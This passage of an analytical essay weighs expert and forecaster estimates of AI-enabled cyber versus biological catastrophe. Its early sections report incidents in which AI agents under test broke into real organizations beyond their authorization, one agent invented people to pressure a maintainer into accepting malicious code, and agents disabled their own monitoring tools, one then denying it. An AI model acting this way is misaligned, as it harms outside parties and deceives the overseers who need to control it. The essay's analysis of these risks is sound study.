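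Anthropic's incidents are weaker evidence of misconduct by the models, because the company had incorrectly told them that they had no internet access, and they mostly took the real systems they found to be part of the exercise. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) therefore calls the breaches closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, which doesn't fit every run. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that one target was a real company and continued the attack. The newest of the three models involved stopped once it realized its target was real.

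AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access to measure their capabilities. In the most serious case, an agent invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) notes that the agent had been told neither to deceive anyone nor to leave outsiders alone. Some of the task descriptions also wrongly implied that the exercise had no permitted solution. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security specialist Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior."

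Agents exceeded their instructions in 1 of every 12 runs at AISI, and broke into real organizations in about 1 of every 23,500 runs that Anthropic reviewed. These figures can't be turned into a general rate, because AISI's agents all had open internet access and its count includes failed attempts.

The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists further cases. A Meta model hacked another company during a test, and Google's Gemini hacked three in May. In June, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for health statistics, which held no personal information. Researchers at the nonprofit Transluce also found failed attempts to get into American and Canadian government websites, though they could not confidently link the Canadian attempts to OpenAI. The same outside firm, Irregular, ran the tests in which Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's models went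 out of bounds, so the cases are less independent than the number of companies makes them look.

Critics told the Associated Press that many of these events were the developers' own security lapses. That is partly right, but researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve. Brian Jackson of the Info-Tech Research Group objects instead that the agents were pursuing a task people had set, not goals they had chosen, and that OpenAI could still shut them down (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, 2026).

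Jackson's objection matters for whether these incidents count as loss of control, which requires that operators can't readily stop the system. AISI stopped its runs within an hour of the first alert. OpenAI also stopped its agents, but only a week after the attack on Hugging Face began, because it hadn't noticed. The agents plainly exceeded what anyone had authorized, but the evidence that people couldn't stop them is much weaker. Whether or not the incidents count as loss of control, they were not misuse. The OECD's database of AI incidents likewise attributes Anthropic's breaches to a malfunction, though the explanation is AI-generated (OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026)).

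### How alarm about agents became alarm about cyber

ABC News reported that the September warnings from Amodei, Altman and Musk followed a series of disclosures about autonomous attacks. In the same story, Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology said vague instructions might lead the next swarm to "attack hospitals instead of Hugging Face." Hospitals are also the standard example of a target for criminals using AI, so a reader could easily take her remark as a warning about criminals.

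Members of Congress used the July incident to argue for several different policies. Days after OpenAI's disclosure, two House members proposed an AI Kill Switch Act that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in a "loss-of-control scenario". Henrys describes such a scenario as a risky action that the developer did not intend (*White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*). That wording might also cover a criminal's use of the model, which the developer wouldn't have intended either. Ted Lieu, one of the sponsors, based his argument for the bill entirely on what agents had done by themselves, and noted that a human who did the same would have committed a felony (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026)).

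According to the Senate Commerce Committee, Senator Maria Cantwell cited the attack on Hugging Face when she called for the government to lead testing of the most advanced models, with help from experts in cybersecurity, biodefense and nuclear security. Such tests may well be a good idea, but an incident in which agents cheated on a hacking exercise is not evidence about pathogens.

In November, Cantwell and Senator Mike Rounds wrote to the White House about "AI-enabled cyber threats". *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026) lists their examples: flaws AI discovered in the programming language PHP, rogue AI disrupting banking services, data breaches at Japanese companies, and a Chinese model that attempted an unauthorized connection during a test. The PHP flaws are evidence of hacking skill, while the banking and Chinese model cases concern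 an AI system's own conduct. The Japanese breaches may have been ordinary crime. The senators asked for better defensive tools and for security standards for agents, which would address different parts of this list.

### The case for hacking as a proxy

Hacking skill is worth watching even if the main worry is autonomous agents. An agent that escaped oversight would probably need to get into computers it had no permission to use, if only to keep running after its operators tried to stop it. A model that can't do this is much less dangerous, so a poor score on hacking tests is reassuring.

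Hacking tests also measure long, independent work. Taking over AISI's simulated company network requires 32 steps, and Astra worked on its browser attack for 29 hours. Few other tests require a model to sustain a plan for so long, recover from failures and reach a result that a computer can check. METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate hearing on "rogue AI" that agents can complete tasks that would take human experts days, and that they work too fast for people to supervise in detail (Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). The ability to work this way is general, even if it is easiest to measure in hacking.

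The July incident strengthens this argument because the agents used skills from the test against a real company. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first disclosure that previously theoretical abilities evidently "do apply in real-world settings". Persistence seems to have contributed to both the skill and the misconduct. A hacker succeeds by looking for other ways in after the obvious ones fail, and AISI explains its agent's deception in almost the same way. OpenAI found that the agents most responsible for the attack had used exceptionally large amounts of reasoning. One of the independent investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and thought it might be the last one.

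### What the proxy hides

A high hacking score is much less informative than a low one, because a model that can attack may not be inclined to. Ten of AISI's 122 runs included unsanctioned actions. Nine were among the 43 runs of Mythos 5 (21%), and one was among the 35 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). Both models are capable hackers. Mythos 5 may be the better one, and its runs weren't fully independent, since later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Still, a sevenfold difference is hard to attribute to skill alone.

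Models can also behave better as they become more skilled at hacking. Anthropic's newest model was the one that stopped on its own, and the company reported in October that its newer models were less likely than Mythos 5 to take such destructive actions. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three isolated incidents. But if conduct does improve while hacking skill increases, someone watching only the hacking scores would conclude that agents were becoming more dangerous.

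Some misconduct involves no hacking, so hacking tests would miss it. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while generating practice tasks on random web pages. In October, OpenAI found that agents doing ordinary coding work had disabled or removed tools for monitoring them, and one then denied it (The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026)). An agent that hides its actions from its operators could be dangerous in a bank or a laboratory without breaking into anything. Trump's June order, which uses cyber capability alone to select models for government review, could overlook a model that behaves this way if it were a mediocre hacker.

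The safeguards also differ. A developer can hinder human attackers by refusing harmful requests, banning accounts and limiting access to its strongest models. These measures would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the user was OpenAI itself and its request was legitimate. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that speakers at a congressional event also distinguished cases where a user directs an agent to do wrong from cases where no person intended the harm, and considered both hard to fit into existing liability law.

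Some safeguards work against both. Anthropic believes that the protections on its public models would have blocked everything its agents did, since a filter that checks a model's actions can work whether a person or the model initiated them. Developers had removed or reduced such protections to measure what the models could do. The protections make similar attacks by released models less likely, but they don't help inside a developer's or tester's own systems, where these incidents occurred.

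To deal with the conduct itself, researchers have to find out why a model behaves as it does. METR wants investigators to have access to models and training data after an incident, and to retrain models without parts of the data to see what changes, according to The Decoder. That could prevent another incident like the Hugging Face one, but it would not stop a criminal who runs an open-weight model. Neither would a kill switch, because no company can shut down a downloaded copy. If officials treat the two dangers as one, they may fund a remedy for one and believe they have dealt with both. Amodei's proposed law avoids this by having outside testers check cyber and loss-of-control risks separately.

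### The comparison without the agents

Excluding the agent incidents weakens only the case for cyber, because there is no public evidence that an agent has ever started a biological weapons project on its own. The table sorts the main evidence for ranking cyber first by how much of it still applies to misuse.

| Evidence | What it concerns | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra | A model's hacking skill | Nearly all, for people who can get such a model without its safeguards |
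| AISI's simulated networks | A model's hacking skill | Nearly all, with the same condition |
| Extortion, theft and espionage since 2025 | Attacks that people chose to make | All |
| Amodei's June essay and Trump's June order | Cyber risk in general | All; both came before the July disclosures |
| The "limited window" letter, August | A coming increase in AI-enabled attacks | Most |
| Hugging Face, Anthropic and AISI incidents | Agents acting without authorization | Only the evidence of skill |
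| Amodei's September warning about infected devices | Misaligned agents | None |

The order in which people expected the dangers therefore doesn't depend on the agents. Senators were asking for action against AI-aided hackers in December 2025, and officials and developers had put cyber first by June. The incidents did add urgency. OpenAI published the "limited window" letter one day after its full report on Hugging Face, so some signatories may have had the swarm in mind. The letter, however, concerns attacks on hospitals and other organizations in general.

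The most important evidence lost by excluding autonomous agents from the comparison is the Hugging Face attack, the best real-world demonstration of skill. The agents found previously unknown flaws in a real company's systems and used them within days, whereas the human attackers in Anthropic's September report had relied on familiar techniques and weaker models. The attack is still partly relevant because it shows what a person could achieve with the same models. But the agents had advantages that an ordinary criminal lacks, including an unreleased model and OpenAI's computing power. OpenAI expects many other models, some of them open-weight, to reach similar ability soon, which would remove the first advantage.

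The record of harm hardly changes if the agent incidents are left out. Neither they nor the human attacks came near any of the catastrophe thresholds, so the number of AI-enabled cyber catastrophes is zero either way.

Forecasts could change more. In the earlier worked example, yearly chances of 5% for a cyber catastrophe (an invented figure) and 1.5% for an epidemic made the cyber catastrophe 77% likely to come first. If autonomous agents accounted for two of the five percentage points, the chance that cyber misuse would come before the epidemic would fall to 67%. It would fall to 50% only if agents accounted for 3.5 points, or 70% of the cyber risk. Someone who mainly fears human attackers can therefore exclude agents and still expect a cyber catastrophe first. Someone whose estimate rose sharply in the summer of 2026 because of Hugging Face may find that most of the increase reflected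 worry about autonomous agents rather than misuse.

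## What forecasters and expert surveys say

In the worked example, a cyber catastrophe with a yearly chance of 5% was more likely to come first than an epidemic with a yearly chance of 1.5%. The 1.5% is a specialist panel's median, but the 5% has no source. Replacing it properly would require one group to estimate the chances of a catastrophic cyberattack and a catastrophic biological attack separately, at the same threshold and over the same years. No published survey appears to include both estimates. Existing surveys cover all AI dangers together, biology alone, or both kinds of misuse without a separate probability for each.

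### The LEAP panel's estimate for any AI-driven event

The broadest estimate comes from the LEAP panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and members of the public gave 35%. Assuming such an event occurs, experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2031 and a 50% chance that it happens by 2035.

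Multiplying the two median answers gives a chance of an event by 2031 of roughly 15% for experts, or about 3% a year, and a little over 17% for superforecasters. This calculation is approximate because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other.

That 3% covers accidents as well as attacks. Forecasters most often expected cyberattacks and infrastructure errors to be the cause, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems, and then by a second tier of transport accidents and deliberate weaponization. This is the closest a large panel has come to ranking cyber risk first, but it reflects how often forecasters expected each cause, not how likely they thought it was. The causes also overlap, since a criminal who uses AI to attack a hospital's network has deliberately weaponized AI.

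The panel's estimates for the death of more than 10% of humanity don't separate the causes either. The median expert gave a 0.08% chance of an AI-related catastrophe of that size by 2030 if AI progress is slow, and a 1% chance if it is rapid. For 2100, the figures were 2% and 10%. Some forecasters argued that AI is becoming part of every route to catastrophe, so it is hard to imagine one without it. If they are right, the label "AI-enabled" will gradually stop being very informative, because an attacker in 2040 will probably have used AI for something, whether or not it made a difference.

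The panel also forecast cybercrime losses. In 2025, victims told the FBI they had lost nearly $21 billion, about twice as much as in 2022. The last column of the table shows what losses would be if they kept doubling every three years.

| Year | Median expert, slow AI progress | Median expert, rapid AI progress | Doubling every three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | $26 billion |
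| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | $42 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | $84 billion |

Even with rapid AI progress, the median expert expected losses in 2031 to be below the recent trend, though experts gave a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more. These forecasts are little help in judging the risk of catastrophe, because $70 billion of losses in a year could consist entirely of small thefts. Many respondents expected the growth to come mainly from deception, such as deepfakes and personalized messages. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* separates crimes that depend on hacking from crimes that only use the internet, such as online fraud. An increase in fraud could double the FBI's total without any attack on infrastructure such as power stations.

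### Why the Delphi study can't rank cyber against biology

Saeri and colleagues asked experts about cyber and biological misuse in a single category, which covers malware, autonomous weapons, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and high-yield explosives. The experts gave this category a 21% chance (95% confidence interval 15.1% to 27.5%) of causing a catastrophe between late 2025 and late 2030 if companies and governments continued their existing practices, and a 12% chance if they made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

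The 21% would be the same if experts attributed 18 points to cyberattacks and 2 to biological weapons, or the reverse. The drop to 12% doesn't separate the two risks either. The researchers deliberately kept the description of the efforts brief, so an expert could have imagined better patching, DNA screening or both.

One of the researchers, Peter Slattery, told MIT Sloan that AI capability was growing fastest in areas such as coding and hacking. His comment suggests that at least some experts may have given cyber risk heavy weight, but the panel did not vote on his claim.

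The weapons and cyberattacks category also ranked first when the researchers asked all the experts to choose the three risks that worried them most; 26.8% included it. Experts had rated severity only for risks in their own field, and specialists may exaggerate the danger they work on, so the wider group's agreement about this category is a useful check on those ratings.

The percentages are less useful for predicting how often such events will happen. Experts gave every one of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2030 even with the additional efforts, and environmental harm got the same 12% as weapons and cyberattacks. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief rather than calibrated frequencies, and found them consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". A tenfold error in either direction could easily reverse the order of two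 risks.

### Estimates for biology alone

The most detailed probabilities concern epidemics. Williams and colleagues surveyed 46 specialists and 22 top generalist forecasters. The 0.3% and 1.5% in the worked example are the specialists' estimates for 2028. The higher one applies if AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on the troubleshooting test, and some of the survey's other twelve scenarios raised the estimate by a similar amount. The generalists' results were similar.

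*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, by Luca Righetti for the research organization GovAI, covers only individuals and very small groups. Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's model and gave their own estimates. The table compares these estimates with a 2024 forecast from Samotsvety, with 90% ranges in brackets where the source gives them.

| Source | Event | Yearly chance now | Yearly chance with stronger AI |
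|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, specialists | Human-caused epidemic, over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, author | Epidemic started by a lone attacker | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| The same, eleven reviewers | Epidemic started by a lone attacker | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Samotsvety | Biological weapons, over 1 million deaths in a year | About 0.2% | Not estimated separately |

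These figures agree fairly well, considering how little anyone can observe. All the estimates for the present are between 0.1% and 0.3%, and both sources that also consider stronger AI estimate that it would multiply the risk by five to seven. But the estimates cover different events, since "human-caused" could include a laboratory accident, while Righetti counted only deliberate attacks. The ranges are also very wide. Righetti's upper limit of 13% a year would make an epidemic more likely than not within five years, while his lower limit of 0.15% is no higher than his central estimate for the present.

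Righetti's model multiplies the number of people who could make a virus without being stopped by the share who would try each year and by the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, which he puts at about 20%. With strong AI help, the number of people who could do it rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The risk rises only sevenfold, because most of the additional people are not biologists, and Righetti assumes that a smaller share of them would try. In that scenario, he puts the share at 0.3 per million for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 0.06 per million for other science and engineering graduates, and 0.02 per million for everyone else.

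Amodei expects the newcomers to be more dangerous than trained biologists. If all 981,000 newcomers were as likely to attempt an attack as the biologists in the model, the yearly chance of an epidemic would be about 6% instead of 1%. Nobody has good data on what share of newcomers would try, so much of the disagreement about lone attackers depends on guesses about motive.

Righetti's higher estimate applies only if a randomized trial shows that AI enables an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to synthesize a virus as complex as influenza, and an expert panel finds that AI helps produce satisfactory attack plans. This condition is also demanding, since the 2025 trial of 153 novices showed no comparable effect on its simpler tasks. If AI could also help attackers discover new viruses, his estimate of expected deaths would rise from 14,000 to 50,000 a year.

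The full text equates 12,000 additional expected deaths a year with about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million per death. The worked example uses the summary's higher figure of $12 million per death, but its ranking is the same with either figure.

### What safeguards do to the biological estimates

In the scenario where AI lets half of non-experts synthesize influenza, safeguards lowered the specialists' estimate from 1.25% to 0.4%, but Williams and colleagues assumed demanding safeguards. Developers would have to secure their models against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety training) and keep the strongest models proprietary, and major economies would have to make DNA screening compulsory.

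Neither condition was met in December 2026. Open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones, and American screening rules covered only federally funded buyers. If AI gives non-experts that much help, the specialists' answers imply an annual risk between 0.4% and 1.25%, probably closer to 1.25%. If it doesn't, the 0.3% baseline is the better guide, and the safeguards could do little to lower it.

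### Estimates for cyber alone

There is no cyber equivalent of the specialists' 0.3% and 1.5% estimates. The closest figure comes from Henderson's group, which used insurance claims to estimate the chance of a $100 billion loss at a little under 1% a year. That estimate predates models that can find software flaws at scale.

GovAI's *Threat Modeling* lists two July 2026 reports on the largest scenarios. John Halstead and Righetti model how AI could help attackers develop worms that damage data. Matthew van der Merwe asks whether AI could enable a catastrophic attack on the American power grid. He concludes that such an attack would have to cut power to around 100 million people for roughly a week, causing roughly 10,000 times as much disruption as the largest recorded cyberattack on a grid.

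The Ukrainian blackout of 2015 supports his comparison. About 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours, or at most 1.4 million customer-hours. A week without power for 100 million people is nearly 17 billion person-hours, about 12,000 times as much. If the death rate that week were double the 9 deaths per 1,000 people a year used earlier, such a blackout would kill about 17,000 people. That is hundreds of times SB 53's threshold but less than a fifth of the biological study's.

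The gap of four orders of magnitude is a strong reason to doubt that the grid scenario will happen in the next year or two. It is a weaker reason to doubt large financial damage, because an attack on shared software could cost $100 billion without affecting the grid.

### Surveys that asked the same people about both

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) comes closest to comparing the two risks directly. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 111 national security practitioners answered questions about cyber and about chemical and biological weapons. Many had worked at the Pentagon, the State Department or the White House.

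| Question | Cyber | Biological and chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI favor attackers? | 57% expect it to in the near term | 52% think it does |
| Will defenders benefit enough? | 88% expect significant or transformational gains for defense | 12% think defense keeps pace |
| Has the danger arrived? | 92% think AI agents can already discover software flaws by themselves | 33% think AI already meaningfully raises the risk of bioweapon development; 37% expect it within two to three years |

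The difference between 57% and 52% is too small to be meaningful, since it amounts to five or six of the 111 respondents. The last row is more informative, because nearly everyone thought the cyber ability already existed, while only a third thought AI had already added to the biological risk. The two questions aren't equivalent, since one concerned finding a flaw, which is an early stage of an attack, and the other concerned a rise in overall risk. Still, this is decent evidence that practitioners think cyber is ahead. They also seem to expect the lead to be short, as 70% thought the biological risk had risen already or would within three years.

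The second row supports Amodei's ranking of the two dangers by how well defenders can cope with them. On severity, the institute asked about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10 million people, and 40% of respondents gave it at least a 5% chance by 2050. They did not divide that chance between cyber and biology.

Seven Samotsvety forecasters considered which of many dangers could kill more than a million people in a single year within the next ten years. Using one threshold for all the dangers is the right design for ranking them. The forecasters gave AI 10%, with individual answers from 1% to 40%, and biological weapons 2.2%. The narrow range for biological weapons, from 2% to 2.5%, is less reassuring than it looks because it comes from three people. Cyberattack was not on the list, though a deadly one could count under AI, war or "the unexpected". Its omission is weak evidence that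 the forecasters didn't see it as a separate way to kill a million people, since they may simply not have thought of it.

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Stephen Casper and his co-authors on 15 October 2026, makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack might happen. It applies SB 53's thresholds to cyber, biological and chemical attacks alike. Its focus on terrorism narrows the scope more than the thresholds do, since a criminal who shut down a payment system for ransom would not obviously count, however much the shutdown cost.

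Casper told the Harvard Gazette that the trends suggest credible risks "within months, or a year or two, if not now". He found the evidence for cyber "pretty convincing" and thought attackers might not need models much stronger than Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol to send swarms of agents against important infrastructure. He was less certain about biology and chemistry, where there is less open research and no major incident has occurred, though he mentioned an attack in India in which people had consulted models about making poisons such as ricin. He didn't give a probability for either risk, but he expected an open-weight model with the cyber abilities of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas.

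### What each exercise can show

| Exercise | Panel | Bearing on which comes first | Bearing on which is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP | AI experts, superforecasters and public, 2026 | Forecasters expected cyberattacks more often than deliberate weaponization, at a low threshold | Chance of 10% of humanity dying, not divided by cause |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 AI experts, late 2025 | None, because one category covers both | None between the two |
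| Williams and colleagues | 46 specialists, 22 forecasters, published 2025 | A rate for epidemics, with no cyber rate to set against it | Only that deaths exceed 100,000 |
| *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* | One author, 11 reviewers, 2025 | A rate for lone attackers, without states or large groups | 100,000 to 10 million deaths per epidemic |
| Institute for Security and Technology | 111 practitioners, 2026 | More agreement that the cyber ability already exists | More hope for defense in cyber |
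| Belfer Center | Casper and co-authors, 2026 | Casper thinks the cyber evidence is firmer | One low threshold for all kinds of attack |
| Samotsvety | Seven forecasters, 2024 | Biological weapons, but no cyber category | Only that deaths exceed 1 million in a year |

### The estimates do not fit together

The Delphi experts gave higher probabilities than the LEAP experts, even though the Delphi study set a higher threshold for deaths or money, which should have made its probabilities lower. The Delphi experts put the chance of a catastrophe from "dangerous capabilities" alone at 21.5% by late 2030, whereas the LEAP experts' answers imply about 15% by 2031 for AI-driven events of every kind.

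The estimates differ partly because Saeri and colleagues report means, while the LEAP figures are medians. If nine people answer 10% and a tenth answers 90%, the median is 10% but the mean is 18%. The Delphi experts could also count harms such as the collapse of democracy, which would meet the LEAP threshold only if they caused enough deaths or financial losses. And they had to spread their probability over five levels of severity, which may have led some to put a little in the top level out of caution. The LEAP figure is probably better for forecasting how soon an event will occur, because the institute asked about a defined event and a date.

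The biological estimates are also hard to reconcile with the LEAP panel's. The specialists estimated that AI matching top virologists would add 1.2 percentage points to the yearly risk of a large epidemic. Over the five and a half years from mid-2026 to the end of 2031, that adds up to about 6%, or two-fifths of the LEAP total. If biological weapons accounted for that much of the total, we would expect the LEAP forecasters to have placed deliberate weaponization in the first tier. Righetti's reviewers estimated an increase of half a percentage point a year, which comes to less than 3% over the same period and fits the LEAP ranking more easily.

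This is a reason to treat 1.5% as the high end of the central estimates rather than as the expert consensus. It doesn't prove that the specialists were too pessimistic, because some LEAP forecasters may not have counted an attack as "AI-driven" if a chatbot only advised the attacker.

We can also use the LEAP answers to get a very rough replacement for the invented 5%. If cyber misuse accounts for a third of the panel's 15%, the yearly chance is about 1%, close to the insurance estimate for a $100 billion loss. The one-third share is a guess, but not an outlandish one for a cause in the first tier.

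| Yearly chance of the epidemic | Source | Chance that cyber comes first, at 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | Specialists' baseline | 77% |
| 0.6% | Righetti's reviewers, with strong AI help | 63% |
| 1.5% | Specialists, if AI matches top virologists | 40% |

Even these figures are tilted toward cyber, because the cyber event needs only 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage to count, while the epidemic needs far more deaths. Counting smaller biological attacks would raise the biological rate. The surveys are therefore some evidence that cyber would come first at low thresholds, but they don't justify the confidence with which people often claim this. If both thresholds were 100,000 deaths, the 1% estimate for cyber would have to be much lower, and biology would probably come first.

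### Who was on the panels

Williams and colleagues recruited specialists from leading molecular biology laboratories, a professional consortium, biosecurity think tanks, and workshops on AI and biosecurity. People who attend such workshops presumably worry about the subject more than most biologists do. But 59% of the specialists had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory work, and the generalist forecasters, who had no professional stake in biosecurity, gave similar answers. Selection bias is therefore unlikely to explain most of the estimated increase.

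The Institute for Security and Technology ran its survey with support from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Almost all respondents (93%) had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. That could have raised their general level of concern, but it gives them no obvious reason to worry more about cyber than biology. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which funded the Delphi study, has more reason to care about cyberattacks than about pandemics. It reviewed the study's design but, according to Saeri and colleagues, did not influence the data or analysis. The panel's members came from 37 countries, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026).

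A bigger problem is that the same people worked on several of these sources. Righetti wrote the lone-attacker model, co-wrote the biological forecasting study and is an author of GovAI's report on worms. Bridget Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute helped him run the survey of his reviewers. Casper is an author of both the Delphi study and the Belfer paper. This overlap is normal in a small field, but it means the three biological estimates in the table amount to only one or two independent opinions.

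### How forecasters have been wrong

o3 matched top virologists years before the specialists in the biological study expected AI to do so. By then, models could probably also give strong answers to long questions about making biological threats, which was another of the listed capabilities. Someone who takes the specialists' answers literally should therefore have been using their 1.5% estimate since April 2025.

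Forecasters underestimated how soon models would pass a written test, but they overestimated what beginners could do with a model's help. Those who predicted the results of the laboratory trial expected about five times as many novices with models to complete the core tasks as did. The 1.5% estimate depends on both judgments. If the specialists raised their estimate because they assumed that a model that passed the test would make novices much more capable, the trial is a reason to lower it, though not all the way to 0.3%, because models have improved since 2025.

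Cyber progress has also been faster than AISI's trend estimates, but a high score is less likely to mislead, because a model that breaks into a real browser has done part of the attack. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study answered before Mythos Preview and Astra, and would probably give cyber more weight if asked again. The LEAP panel already knew about Mythos Preview, and some members took Anthropic's decision to withhold it as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived.

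The median expert on that panel gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict a model's initial public release on safety grounds by 2028. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count the suspension, because Anthropic had already released the models.

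The institute surveys the LEAP panel repeatedly, so it could use the panel to settle much of the uncertainty with fairly little extra effort. It could ask forecasters for the yearly chance that people using AI cause a cyber event exceeding each of three thresholds, $100 billion in damage, 1,000 deaths and 100,000 deaths, and then ask the same about a biological event. Forecasters would need to exclude accidents and AI agents that act without authorization. If they rated a cyber event as more likely at $100 billion and a biological event as more likely at 100,000 deaths, the threshold at which the order changes would be more useful to a government than either ranking.
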